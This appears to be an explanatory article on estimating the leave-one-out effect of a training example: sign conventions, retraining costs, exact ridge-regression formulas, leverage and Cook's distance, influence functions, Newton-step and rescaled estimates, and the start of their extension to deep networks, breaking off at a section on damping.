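# Estimating the effect of removing one training example from a deep network

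## What is the leave-one-out effect of a training example?

The leave-one-out (LOO) effect of a training example is the change in a trained model when that example is deleted from the training data and the model is trained again. Statisticians studied such deletions in small regression problems from the 1970s on, and machine-learning researchers later applied the idea to deep networks. The LOO effect gives a precise meaning to the question of how much a model depends on one training example. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) mentions debugging, data curation and payment to rights holders as reasons for asking this question.

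Retraining a large network once per example takes too much compute for almost everyone, so most of the research concerns estimates. We can judge an estimate only if we know what quantity it approximates, and the one-sentence definition above leaves much of that unspecified.

### Weights, losses and slopes

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in that chain are its weights, collected in a list $\theta$. For example $i$ the network produces an output $f_i(\theta)$, and the per-example loss $\ell_i(\theta)$ measures how far that output lies from the correct label: close to zero for a confident right answer, large for a confident wrong one. Training is a search for weights that make the following sum small over all $N$ examples:

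$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\ell_i(\theta) + \mathcal{R}(\theta)$$

The last term is the regulariser, a penalty that discourages extreme network weights (usually a constant times the sum of their squares). The multiplier $w_i$ is the weight of the training example, not a network weight. It equals 1 in ordinary training, and removing the example sets it to 0. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) also describes datasets as lists of such multipliers. Because a multiplier can also take values in between, such as 0.5, we can differentiate with respect to it.

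The gradient of a loss lists how fast the loss rises as each network weight increases. Training programs repeatedly compute the gradient on a small batch of examples and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction. One pass through all the data is an epoch. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It measures curvature, or how steeply the training loss climbs as the weights move away from their trained values. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so even a small image network with 62,000 weights has a Hessian of nearly four billion entries.

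The held-out loss is the average loss on data that played no part in training, and it is usually the number people care about.

For example, suppose a model has a single weight $\theta$, which it predicts for every input. The four training labels are 1, 2, 3 and 10, the loss is half the squared error, and there is no regulariser. Training then yields the mean, $\theta = 4$. The four gradients at that point are 3, 2, 1 and −6, which sum to zero because the total loss is at its minimum. Deleting the example with label 10 leaves gradients that sum to 6 and a total curvature of 3 (one unit per example), so the weight falls by 6/3 = 2, to the new mean of 2. The change in the weight is therefore the deleted example's gradient divided by the curvature of the remaining examples' loss. Estimates for deep networks use the same two quantities, but both are harder to compute.

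### After minus before

Write $\theta_*$ for the weights trained on all the data and $\theta_*^{\setminus i}$ for the weights trained without example $i$. An effect is always the value after removal minus the value before:

- on the weights, $\theta_*^{\setminus i} - \theta_*$
- on the output for example $j$, $f_j(\theta_*^{\setminus i}) - f_j(\theta_*)$
- on the loss for example $j$, $\ell_j(\theta_*^{\setminus i}) - \ell_j(\theta_*)$

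In the four-label model, deleting the example labelled 10 has an effect of −2 on the weight. The deletion raises the loss on that example from 18 to 32, an effect of +14, and lowers the loss on the example labelled 2 from 2 to 0, an effect of −2. A positive effect on a loss means that including the example in training had lowered that loss.

*The Memory Perturbation Equation* (Nickl, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses this convention and also writes the objective as a sum. Other papers use different conventions, so their numbers must be converted before they can be compared. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) averages the losses, and its influence function (a formula that uses gradients and curvature to estimate removal effects) gives the response to increasing an example's weight. Multiplying that response by $-1/N$ gives the estimated removal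 effect. The paper also includes the regulariser in the per-example losses, so deleting an example also deletes a small part of the penalty, which hardly matters when $N$ is large.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) subtracts in the opposite order, taking the value before removal minus the value after. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) uses the same order but measures the probability of a correct answer, where most other papers measure loss, so its positive numbers again mark examples that helped.

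### Effects on itself and effects on others

The effect is a self-effect when $i$ and $j$ are the same example and a cross-effect when they differ. In a cross-effect, $j$ may be another training example or a held-out one.

If training finds the true minimum both times, the self-effect on the loss cannot be negative. If the retrained weights had a lower loss on the deleted example than the original weights, their total loss on the full training set would also be lower, because their total loss on the remaining examples is already no higher. That would contradict the original weights being the minimum. Deep-network training seldom reaches an exact minimum, so this guarantee is only a rough guide for deep networks. Cross-effects can have either sign.

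Large self-effects are also much more common than large cross-effects. Feldman and Zhang estimated both on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For about 32% of the training images, leaving the image out lowered the probability of classifying that same image correctly by at least 0.3. They found only 1,641 pairs of a training image and a test image of the same class in which the training image had a self-effect of at least 0.25 and an effect of at least 0.15 on the test image. These pairs involved 2.92% of the test images. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, concludes that a large self-effect does not distinguish a rare but useful example from a mislabelled one, since the network has to memorise both. Only the mislabelled example can be expected not to help the network classify other images.

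Researchers choose between self-effects and cross-effects according to their purpose. To find wrong labels in a set of emails, Koh and Liang ranked the training emails by estimated self-effect, and to explain a particular prediction, they estimated cross-effects on that prediction. Success at estimating one kind of effect should not be taken as success at estimating the other, because a method may predict very well which images a network would misclassify if it had not been trained on them, yet be poor at identifying the training examples that caused a test error.

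### The leave-one-out loss

Take each training example in turn, train without it, record the loss on it, and average:

$$\text{LOO loss} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\theta_*^{\setminus i})$$

*Generalization Through The Lens Of Leave-One-Out Error* (Bachmann, Hofmann and Lucchi, 2022) defines the LOO loss as an average over the training examples; Nickl and colleagues use the sum, which is $N$ times larger. Each term is the ordinary training loss on example $i$ plus the self-effect on that loss. The LOO loss is therefore the average training loss plus the average self-effect, and it does not include cross-effects. For the labels 1, 2, 3 and 10, the average training loss is 6.25 and the LOO loss is about 11.1, most of it due to the 10.

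The leave-one-out (LOO) loss is used as a stand-in for the held-out loss because each example is scored by a model trained without it. Bachmann and colleagues point out that practitioners cannot always spare enough data for a separate test set, which the LOO loss does not need. Nickl and colleagues use estimates of the LOO loss to choose the strength of the regulariser and to track a network's performance on unseen data during training.

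### What exact retraining costs

If a network takes one hour to train on one graphics processor (GPU), retraining it once for each image in a training set of 50,000 takes 50,000 GPU-hours, or 5.7 years on a single GPU and three weeks on a hundred. The model trained without image $i$ gives both the self-effect of $i$ and its cross-effect on any other example, so measuring cross-effects requires no further retraining.

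Training is partly random, so retraining once without each image may give mostly noise. Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating each probability with an error (standard deviation) of $\sigma$ takes around $1/\sigma^2$ runs per example. For $\sigma = 0.1$, that is 100 runs for each of 50,000 images, or five million runs, which would take 570 GPU-years at one GPU-hour per run. They instead trained a few thousand networks (4,000 for the CIFAR-100 image set, 2,000 for ImageNet), each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the networks trained with a given image to those trained without it. Every network then contributes to the estimate for every image. This method estimates a slightly different quantity, the effect of an example within a random subset of the data.

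The alternative is to measure the effect properly, but for only a few examples. *LoRIF* (2026), which introduces a method for computing attribution scores from compressed gradients, includes such a test on GPT2-small, a language model with 124 million weights. The test removed 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of just 1,024 text sequences and retrained the model after each removal, using 50 random seeds. With one full-data run per seed, this took 2,550 training runs. Sindlinger and colleagues call one retraining per example infeasible for large language models.

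### Which retraining?

"Train again" can mean several procedures, which can give different results. A cold start repeats all of training from the original initial weights, without the example. A warm start continues from the trained weights, without the example. In the four-label model the choice makes no difference, because there is only one minimum. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) explains why it matters for networks. A network with more weights than training examples has many minima, and where training ends up depends on where it began. Even with a bowl-shaped loss that has a flat bottom, gradient descent settles at the minimum nearest its starting point, so cold and warm starts on identical data can stop in different places.

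The gap can also appear in performance. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019), networks trained first on half the data and then on all of it did worse on unseen data than networks trained on all of it from scratch, although their training accuracy was no lower. This experiment added data, whereas a leave-one-out experiment removes it, so it shows that the starting point matters but does not measure how much it matters when one example is removed.

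Warm starts are a problem if the network had not finished training, because further steps will change it even if no example is removed. The convolutional network (a standard type of image model) that Koh and Liang used had not finished, because another 500,000 steps on the full data lowered its training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. Bae and colleagues regard this extra change as a nuisance that contaminates the measured effect. Comparing with a control run that continues for just as long with the example still included would remove at least part of it.

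The leave-one-out effect depends on the number of training steps, even when training isn't random. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) shows that two such training runs whose losses differ only slightly can drift further apart as training continues. An effect measured after a hundred steps may therefore have little in common with one measured after a hundred thousand.

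The leave-one-out effect also depends on the random seed, which fixes the initial weights and the order of the batches. Changing the seed changes the trained network even when the data stay the same, and this change can be much larger than the effect of removing one example. Ilyas and Engstrom hold the seed fixed and define the effect for one particular network. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) averages over many seeds to get an "expected leave-one-out" score. Even with a fixed seed, if the program closes the gap left by the removed example, every later batch shifts by one example and no longer matches the batch in the original run. The *LoRIF* experiment avoided this by shrinking the affected batch from eight examples to seven and leaving the others unchanged.

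Put side by side, four well-specified experiments turn out to have measured rather different things:

| Experiment | Effect measured | Retraining | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Liang, convolutional network | Cross-effect on the loss for one misclassified test image | Warm start, 30,000 steps | The 100 with the largest estimated influence |
| Bae and colleagues, MNIST networks | Cross-effect on test loss | Cold start from the same initial weights; also warm start, for half the original epochs | 20 at random |
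| Nickl and colleagues, three image networks | Self-effect on the predicted class probabilities | Warm start, 200 or 300 epochs | 1,000, 1,000 and 100 at random |
| *LoRIF*, GPT2-small | Cross-effect on the loss for 487 validation texts | Same initial weights and batch order, averaged over 50 seeds | 50 at random |

### Comparing a score with the measured effect

The result of most such experiments is a correlation between estimated and measured effects. Pearson correlation measures how closely a plot of the estimates against the measurements follows a straight line. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear trend, and a few extreme points can dominate it. Spearman correlation replaces each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It equals 1 whenever the estimates are in the right order, even if their sizes are wrong.

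Suppose four deletions change a test loss by 0.001, 0.002, 0.003 and 0.004, and a method predicts 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The Spearman correlation is 1 and the Pearson correlation is 0.89, yet every prediction is at least a hundred times too large. If the last prediction had been 0.4, the Pearson correlation would also have been 1, since multiplying every prediction by the same positive number changes neither correlation. Such errors in scale don't affect a search for the most suspicious labels, which uses only the order of the predictions, but they do distort an estimate of the LOO loss, which depends on the sizes of the self-effects. In practice, Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two earlier methods to the right spread before plotting them against measured losses.

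The Pearson and Spearman correlations can also differ greatly. For VGG13, an image network, Bae and colleagues compared influence estimates with cold-start retraining for 20 deletions and found a Pearson correlation of 0.45 but a Spearman correlation of −0.07. In a sample this small, one or two unusually large effects may be enough to produce this difference.

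## How can a removal be computed without retraining in a linear model?

For linear regression with squared error, an exact formula gives the effect of removing an example, using only quantities from the model trained on all the data. The formula is exact because the curvature of squared error is the same at all weights. For logistic regression and most other models, the curvature changes with the weights, so the formula is approximate.

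### The exact formula for ridge regression

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Its output for example $i$ is $f_i(\theta) = x_i^\top\theta$, where $x_i$ lists the features. Ridge regression minimises half the squared error plus the penalty $\delta\|\theta\|^2/2$. Its Hessian is

$$H = \sum_{j=1}^{N} x_j x_j^\top + \delta I$$

At the minimum the gradient is zero, which means that $H\theta_* = \sum_j x_j y_j$, where $y_j$ is the label. Removing example $i$ takes $x_i x_i^\top$ out of the Hessian and $x_i y_i$ out of the sum, so the retrained weights satisfy

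$$(H - x_i x_i^\top)\,\theta_*^{\setminus i} = H\theta_* - x_i y_i$$

Now subtract $(H - x_i x_i^\top)\,\theta_*$ from both sides:

$$(H - x_i x_i^\top)(\theta_*^{\setminus i} - \theta_*) = x_i\,(x_i^\top\theta_* - y_i) = x_i e_i$$

Here $e_i$ is the prediction error, the prediction minus the label. The product $x_i e_i$ is the gradient of the deleted example's loss, so the change in the weights is that gradient divided by the curvature that remains after the deletion, as in the four-label model.

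This still seems to require a new matrix inversion for every example. The Sherman-Morrison identity avoids that, because it gives the inverse of the reduced matrix in terms of the inverse we already have:

$$(H - x_i x_i^\top)^{-1} = H^{-1} + \frac{H^{-1}x_i x_i^\top H^{-1}}{1 - v_i}, \qquad v_i = x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i$$

Multiplying by $x_i e_i$ and collecting terms gives the change in the weights, and one more multiplication by $x_i^\top$ gives the self-effect on the output:

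$$\theta_*^{\setminus i} - \theta_* = \frac{H^{-1}x_i e_i}{1 - v_i}, \qquad f_i(\theta_*^{\setminus i}) - f_i(\theta_*) = \frac{v_i e_i}{1 - v_i}$$

Multiplying by $x_j^\top$ instead gives the cross-effect on the output for example $j$. Adding the self-effect to the old error $e_i$ gives the retrained model's error on the deleted example, $e_i/(1 - v_i)$. The LOO loss is half the average of the squares of these errors, and computing it requires one fit and one matrix inversion. Nickl and colleagues give a similar derivation and also obtain the formula from Bayes' rule.

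### Leverage

Statisticians call $v_i$ the leverage of example $i$. It depends on the inputs but not on the labels. If the label $y_i$ rises by 1 and we refit the model, the prediction for that example rises by $v_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, and it is high for an example with unusual features because few other examples constrain the prediction there. It is also proportional to the variance of the prediction, which is why $v_i$ also stands for the prediction variance in the Bayesian treatment.

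The self-effect is a product of error and leverage, so neither is enough by itself. This was the practical problem that Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, set out to solve. Analysts at the time looked at two numbers for each data point, its studentised residual $t_i$ (the error divided by its standard error) and the variance of that error, and had no rule for combining them. Cook took the deletion formula from a 1974 paper by Beckman and Trussell and used it to measure how far the whole set of weights moves. The result, now known as Cook's distance, is

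$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{v_i}{1 - v_i}$$

where $p$ is the number of weights. One of Cook's illustrations has four points with studentised residuals of 1, 1.73, 3 and 5.2 and leverages of 0.9, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. They look very different, but all four have the same Cook's distance. In a set of economic data for 1947 to 1962, the year with the largest studentised residual was 1956 and the year with the highest leverage was 1962. The year whose removal moved the weights furthest was 1951, which was at the top of neither list.

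Cook also found that in unregularised linear regression, removing an example changes the prediction for that example at least as much as it changes any other prediction, if we measure each change in units of the prediction's standard error. An example with a negligible self-effect in these units therefore has negligible cross-effects too.

The formula fails when $v_i = 1$. Without a regulariser, this happens if, say, only one example has a non-zero value for some feature. Once we delete that example, the remaining data don't determine the feature's weight.

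### The first-order estimate

Five years before Cook's paper, Louis Jaeckel at Bell Laboratories had described a more general method in *The Infinitesimal Jackknife* (1972). The jackknife, an older technique, recomputes an estimate with each observation omitted in turn, to measure the estimate's variance and reduce its bias. Jaeckel gave each observation a weight, like the multiplier $w_i$ in the training loss. He lowered the weight slightly, rather than to zero, and took the limit as the reduction approached zero. This replaces a refit with a derivative, which exists for any estimate that depends smoothly on the weights. For an estimate defined by setting a sum of gradients to zero, the derivative is the negative of one observation's gradient divided by the total curvature.

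In machine learning this derivative is usually called an influence function, a term from robust statistics. In *A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife*, Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues (2018) use it to replace the repeated refits of cross-validation, and report that this can be an order of magnitude faster.

For ridge regression we can compare the derivative with the exact answer. Suppose we remove a fraction $\epsilon$ of example $i$, so that its weight in the training loss is $1 - \epsilon$. The same algebra as before gives

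$$\theta_*^{\epsilon} - \theta_* = \frac{\epsilon\,H^{-1}x_i e_i}{1 - \epsilon v_i}, \qquad \frac{d\theta_*^{\epsilon}}{d\epsilon} = \frac{H^{-1}x_i e_i}{(1 - \epsilon v_i)^2}$$

At $\epsilon = 0$ the derivative is $H^{-1}x_i e_i$. The first-order estimate assumes that the weights keep moving at this initial rate until the example is fully removed. It predicts a self-effect on the output of $v_i e_i$, which is the exact result without the factor $1/(1 - v_i)$. The actual rate increases during the removal because the remaining curvature shrinks as the example's weight falls.

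In linear regression, the first-order estimate therefore equals the true effect multiplied by $1 - v_i$, so it has the right sign but is always too small. It misses 1% of the effect at a leverage of 0.01 and 90% at a leverage of 0.9. It can also rank examples in the wrong order. An example with error 1 and leverage 0.9 has a self-effect of 9 and a first-order estimate of 0.9. An example with error 2 and leverage 0.5 has a smaller self-effect, 2, but a larger first-order estimate, 1.

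### A worked example

Suppose we fit a line through the origin, without a regulariser, to three points with $x = (1, 1, 2)$ and $y = (1, 2, 6)$. The only weight is the slope. The Hessian is $1 + 1 + 4 = 6$ and the sum of $x_j y_j$ is $1 + 2 + 12 = 15$, so the slope is $15/6 = 2.5$ and the predictions are 2.5, 2.5 and 5.

Removing the third point leaves a Hessian of 2 and a sum of 3, so the slope changes by −1 to 1.5. The formula gives the same change. The error is −1, so $H^{-1}x_3e_3 = -1/3$. The leverage is $4/6 = 2/3$, and dividing by $1 - 2/3$ gives −1. The first-order estimate omits this division and gives $-1/3$.

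| Point removed | Error $e$ | Leverage $v$ | Slope change, exact | Slope change, first-order | LOO error, exact | LOO error, first-order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.80 | 1.75 |
| (1, 2) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| (2, 6) | −1.0 | 0.67 | −1.00 | −0.33 | −3.00 | −1.67 |

The first point has the largest error, but removing the third changes the slope more than three times as much as removing the first. The slope also changes faster as the third point loses weight. Halving its weight moves the slope from 2.5 to 2.25, a quarter of the total change, and removing the remaining half produces the other three quarters.

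The sum of squared errors is 3.5 on the training data, 12.6 with exact LOO errors, and about 6.2 with first-order errors. The third point contributes 9 of the 12.6. The first-order estimate is close for the other two points, but it misses about 70% of the gap between the training error and the LOO error because most of that gap comes from the third point, the only one with high leverage.

### Logistic regression and the Newton step

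Logistic regression converts the output $f_i$ into the probability that the label is 1, $p_i = 1/(1 + e^{-f_i})$. The gradient for one example is $g_i = (p_i - y_i)\,x_i$, again an error times the input. Its contribution to the Hessian is $p_i(1 - p_i)\,x_i x_i^\top$, which depends on the weights through $p_i$. Removing an example changes the weights and therefore the Hessian, so no exact formula for the removal is available.

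The usual substitute is one step of Newton's method on the reduced data. We replace the loss on the remaining examples by the quadratic function that has the same gradient and curvature at the trained weights, and jump to the minimum of that function. Since the full gradient is zero at the trained weights, the gradient of what remains is $-g_i$, and the step is

$$\theta_*^{\setminus i} - \theta_* \approx H_{\setminus i}^{-1}\,g_i = \frac{H^{-1}g_i}{1 - h_i}, \qquad h_i = p_i(1 - p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i$$

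where $H_{\setminus i}$ is the Hessian without example $i$. The second form follows from Sherman-Morrison, and $h_i$ is the leverage for logistic regression. The Newton step thus puts back the factor that the influence function leaves out. For squared error it reproduces the exact formula.

Pregibon (1981), in *Logistic Regression Diagnostics*, developed measures of this kind from quantities that a fitting program already computes. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, credit him with the early observation that a single Newton step is remarkably accurate for leave-one-out estimates in logistic regression. According to Patrick Breheny's lecture notes on regression, the one-step values are usually good but can be far off for a point with very large influence.

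A logistic model with only a constant term shows how the Newton step can improve on the influence function but still fail. Suppose two of its ten training labels are 1, so the trained weight is $\ln(2/8) = -1.39$. Removing one of the two positive examples and retraining gives a weight of $\ln(1/8) = -2.08$, a change of −0.69. The influence function predicts −0.50 and the Newton step −0.56. The Newton step is closer because it accounts for having one fewer example, but it still computes the curvature of the remaining examples with the old probability of 0.2, which falls to 0.11 after retraining. If only one of the ten labels is 1, removing it leaves only zeros. Retraining without a regulariser then decreases the weight without limit, but the Newton step predicts a change of only −1.11.

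### Removing several examples

For a single example, the influence function and the Newton step take almost the same amount of computation in logistic regression. The difference is larger for a set $T$ of examples. The influence function for the set is the sum of the individual ones, so it needs no further matrix inversion. The Newton step is $H_{\setminus T}^{-1}\sum_{i\in T} g_i$, which requires a new inverse for every set. It also isn't additive, whereas an additive score lets us find the ten examples with the largest combined effect by taking the ten highest scores.

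Rubinstein and Hopkins propose a compromise, the rescaled influence function, which computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds the results. The sum equals the Newton step when only one example is removed, but when several are removed, it does not account for how removing one raises the leverage of another.

In the three-point regression, removing the first and third points leaves only (1, 2), so the slope changes by −0.5. The Newton step gives this change exactly. The influence function gives $0.25 - 0.33 = -0.08$, and the rescaled version gives $0.30 - 1.00 = -0.70$, which is closer but too large in magnitude. With only three data points, the interaction between the two removals is unusually strong.

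| Estimate | Matrix inversions | Additive | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function | One for all removals | Yes | Too small when leverage is high |
| Newton step | One per set; one in total for single removals in linear and logistic regression | No | Exact for squared error, close for logistic regression unless the curvature changes a lot |
| Rescaled influence function | One for all removals in linear and logistic regression | Yes | Same as the Newton step for one example; misses interactions within a set |

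Rubinstein and Hopkins compared the three estimates on five classification tasks with images, emails and sounds. For each task they trained a logistic regression, usually on features from a fixed neural network. They then removed sets of 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, refitted the model, and recorded the changes in test predictions, test loss and loss on the full training set, including the removed examples. The rescaled estimates nearly always agreed with the refitted model and with the Newton step, while the influence function typically underestimated the change.

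The influence function can still rank examples well despite underestimating their effects. If most examples have about the same leverage, its estimates are too small by about the same factor and still correlate strongly with the true effects. In classifying cats and dogs, however, the factor varied between different ways of choosing the sets, and the influence function ranked some of the sets in the wrong order. The rescaled estimate also had visible errors on the sound recordings and on the smallest subsets of a collection of film reviews.

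Most of these tests removed groups of examples, but one experiment removed single examples. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a mislabelled test image to the training set of a truck-or-car classifier and predicted how removing it would change the output for that same image. This tests the self-effect of an example with a large error. The influence function's estimate was again too small, and the rescaled estimate, which is identical to a Newton step here, was much closer.

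### When weights are as numerous as examples

Without a regulariser, the leverages of all $N$ examples add up to the number of weights $d$ (in the three-point regression, $1/6 + 1/6 + 2/3 = 1$), so the average leverage is $d/N$. With a hundred weights and a million examples, the average is 0.0001, and the missing factor rarely matters. With half as many weights as examples, the average is 0.5. If every example had that leverage, the true LOO squared error would be 4 times the training squared error, while the first-order estimate would be 2.25 times the training squared error.

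When a linear model has more weights than examples and only a weak regulariser, the first-order estimate can miss almost all of the effect of a removal. Such a model can fit its training data almost perfectly, which leaves errors near 0 and leverages near 1. If an example has an error of 0.01 and a leverage of 0.99, removing it raises its error to 1, but the first-order estimate is 0.02.

Rubinstein and Hopkins varied the ratio of examples to weights in the film-review data by discarding part of the training set. The influence function was accurate when examples far outnumbered the 512 weights and became less accurate as the number of examples fell. On a set of dog and fish photographs with 1,800 examples and 2,048 weights, it was accurate only under strong regularisation, which lowers the leverage of every example.

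Can we trust the Newton step in this regime? Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error*, prove that we can, under certain conditions. Their method, approximate leave-one-out (ALO), fits the model once, takes a Newton step for each example and averages the resulting losses. It covers linear, logistic and Poisson regression, among others. With $\dot\ell_i$ and $\ddot\ell_i$ for the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the output, the estimated output for the deleted example is

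$$x_i^\top\theta_* + \frac{\dot\ell_i}{\ddot\ell_i}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1 - h_i}$$

For squared error the added term is $v_i e_i/(1 - v_i)$, as before.

The proof lets $N$ and $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio, and $d$ may exceed $N$. It assumes that:

- the inputs are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution, scaled so that outputs stay of ordinary size
- the slope of the loss stays bounded, up to powers of $\log N$, and the second derivatives of the loss and the regulariser change smoothly
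- the curvature of the reduced training loss stays above some constant $\nu > 0$ everywhere on the line between the original and the retrained weights

Under these assumptions, the largest error among the $N$ estimated outputs shrinks like $1/\sqrt{N}$, apart from powers of $\log N$, and so does the error in the average LOO loss. A first-order estimate could not have such a guarantee in general, because the leverages do not shrink when $d/N$ is fixed.

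The assumption about curvature matters most when $d$ exceeds $N$. The data then provide no curvature in some directions, so all of it has to come from the regulariser. The error bound grows at least as fast as $1/\nu^3$ when $\nu$ becomes small. In the experiments, ALO also became worse at extremely small regularisation strengths, especially with more weights than examples. Rahnama Rad and Maleki do not regard this as serious, because the strengths that minimise the LOO loss tend to be far from those values.

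The Gaussian assumption seems less important. In a test using a model with 10,000 weights and 3,133 observations recorded from neurons in a rat's brain, the inputs were mostly zeros and far from Gaussian. ALO still followed the exact LOO values closely, and took 7 seconds compared with nearly 17 hours for the exact calculation.

### How large are the errors?

Most earlier guarantees for the Newton step assumed that the training loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount at all possible weights. Logistic regression violates this assumption because its curvature shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. A regulariser restores a minimum curvature, but in practice regularisers are weak and the resulting bounds are very large. Some of these bounds increase with the number of examples at regularisation strengths that work well for prediction.

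Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, need the curvature only in a small region around the point where the Newton step ends. If the curvature stayed constant during the step, the gradient of the loss on the remaining examples would be zero at the end, so any leftover gradient comes from changes in curvature along the way. If the loss curves upwards strongly enough near the end point, a small leftover gradient means that a minimum is close by. For a convex loss (one with no separate local minima), this minimum is the retrained model.

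They then work out the typical errors for logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. When one example is removed, ignoring constants and logarithms, the Newton step differs from the retrained weights by $d/N^2$, and the influence function differs from the Newton step by $d^{3/2}/N^2$. The influence function's error is therefore larger by a factor of about $\sqrt{d}$. Removing the example moves the weights by roughly $\sqrt{d}/N$, so the relative error is about $\sqrt{d}/N$ for the Newton step and $d/N$, the average leverage, for the influence function. With 100 weights and a million examples, both errors are tiny, and either estimate would do for most purposes.

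These rates hold only if $d$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{N}$, which for a million examples means far fewer than 1,000 weights. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no abrupt change beyond that limit, and one of their experiments gives some support. With 65,536 artificial examples and 512 weights, twice the square root of $N$, the Newton step was still substantially more accurate than the influence function. If the rates did extend to models with about as many weights as examples ($d \approx N$), the relative error would be of order one for the influence function and about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for the Newton step, which fits the result of Rahnama Rad and Maleki.

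The same experiment showed a weakness of the rescaled influence function. Removing a random tenth of the data lowers the total curvature by about a tenth, but summing the effects of single removals does not account for this drop. When $k$ of the $N$ examples are removed, multiplying the sum by $N/(N - k)$ corrects for the drop and brings the accuracy close to that of the Newton step. The correction is negligible for a single example.

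The paper that introduced the rescaled influence function includes a theorem that bounds the distance between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step. It covers $d$ close to $N$, and even larger $d$ with a regulariser. For a single example, this distance is zero anyway. When a set of examples is removed from a linear regression with Gaussian inputs and somewhat more examples than weights, the two agree well as long as the set is much smaller than $N/\sqrt{d}$, which is about 140 examples for $N = 10{,}000$ and $d = 5{,}000$. The theorem does not bound the distance from either of them to the retrained model, and Rubinstein and Hopkins rely on their experiments and on earlier work for that comparison.

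For models with many weights and a convex loss, the best-supported choice is therefore the Newton step with a regulariser that is not too weak. A deep network's loss is not convex, so the local argument of Rubinstein and Hopkins, if its conditions hold, proves only that the reduced loss has a local minimum near the end of the Newton step, and retraining may finish at a different one.

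## How do influence functions carry the calculation over to deep networks?

Koh and Liang brought the first-order estimate to deep networks in 2017. The estimate needs only a gradient for each example and the Hessian of the training loss, and a network has both. But the derivation relies on conditions that networks rarely meet, and the Hessian is too large to invert. Much of the work since then replaces the inverse Hessian with something more stable or easier to compute, and each replacement changes the resulting estimates.

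### The derivation

Reduce the weight of example $i$ in the training loss from 1 to $1-\epsilon$, and let $\theta^\epsilon$ be the network weights that minimise the new loss. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta^\epsilon) - \epsilon\,\nabla\ell_i(\theta^\epsilon) = 0$$

This equation holds for every $\epsilon$, so we can differentiate it with respect to $\epsilon$:

$$\left[\nabla^2\mathcal{L}(\theta^\epsilon) - \epsilon\,\nabla^2\ell_i(\theta^\epsilon)\right]\frac{d\theta^\epsilon}{d\epsilon} - \nabla\ell_i(\theta^\epsilon) = 0$$

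At $\epsilon = 0$ the bracket is the Hessian $H$. With $g_i$ for the gradient of example $i$ at the trained weights, the derivative is $H^{-1}g_i$. The chain rule then gives the rate of change of the loss on a test example $j$, and following that rate all the way to $\epsilon = 1$ gives the influence function's estimate of the cross-effect:

$$\ell_j(\theta_*^{\setminus i}) - \ell_j(\theta_*) \approx g_j^\top H^{-1} g_i$$

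The first equation assumes that training has reached a minimum. If it has only come close, the gradient of the full training loss is not quite zero. Koh and Liang show that a Newton step from such weights is roughly the sum of two parts. One follows the leftover gradient and is the same whichever example we remove, and the other is the influence function. Unfinished training therefore distorts comparisons between examples less than it distorts the absolute sizes of the effects.

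Solving for the derivative assumes that the Hessian exists and has an inverse. Koh and Liang studied a linear classifier whose loss has a kink, where no second derivative exists, so they computed the scores from a smoothed version of the loss.

The last step assumes that the change in the parameters is small, because it uses the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ for the whole removal and treats the test loss as linear over that change. In linear regression, using the slope at $\epsilon = 0$ leaves out the factor $1/(1 - v_i)$. In a network, the curvature also changes as the parameters move.

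### Too large to store, unsafe to invert

A network with one million weights is small by current standards, but its Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries. At four bytes each, they fill four terabytes, or two if we store only one of each symmetric pair. Koh and Liang estimate that forming and inverting the Hessian takes about $Np^2 + p^3$ operations for $N$ examples and $p$ weights. With 50,000 examples and a million weights, this is roughly $10^{18}$ operations, or three hours on a processor that performs $10^{14}$ per second, so memory is the tighter limit at this size. For a billion weights, the matrix would fill four million terabytes and the inversion would take about 300,000 years on the same processor.

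Inverting the Hessian would be risky even with unlimited memory. The Hessian's eigenvectors are perpendicular directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along it. Multiplying the gradient by the inverse Hessian divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue. If an eigenvalue is zero, the inverse doesn't exist. If it is tiny, the division magnifies small errors in the gradient. Negative eigenvalues, which occur where the loss curves downwards, reverse the sign of part of the score.

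Suppose a model has two weights, with curvature 1 along the first and 0.001 along the second, and the gradient of the test loss is (1, 1). The score of a training example is then its first gradient entry divided by 1, plus its second divided by 0.001. An entry of 0.001 in the flat second direction therefore adds as much to the score as an entry of 1 in the first.

### Damping

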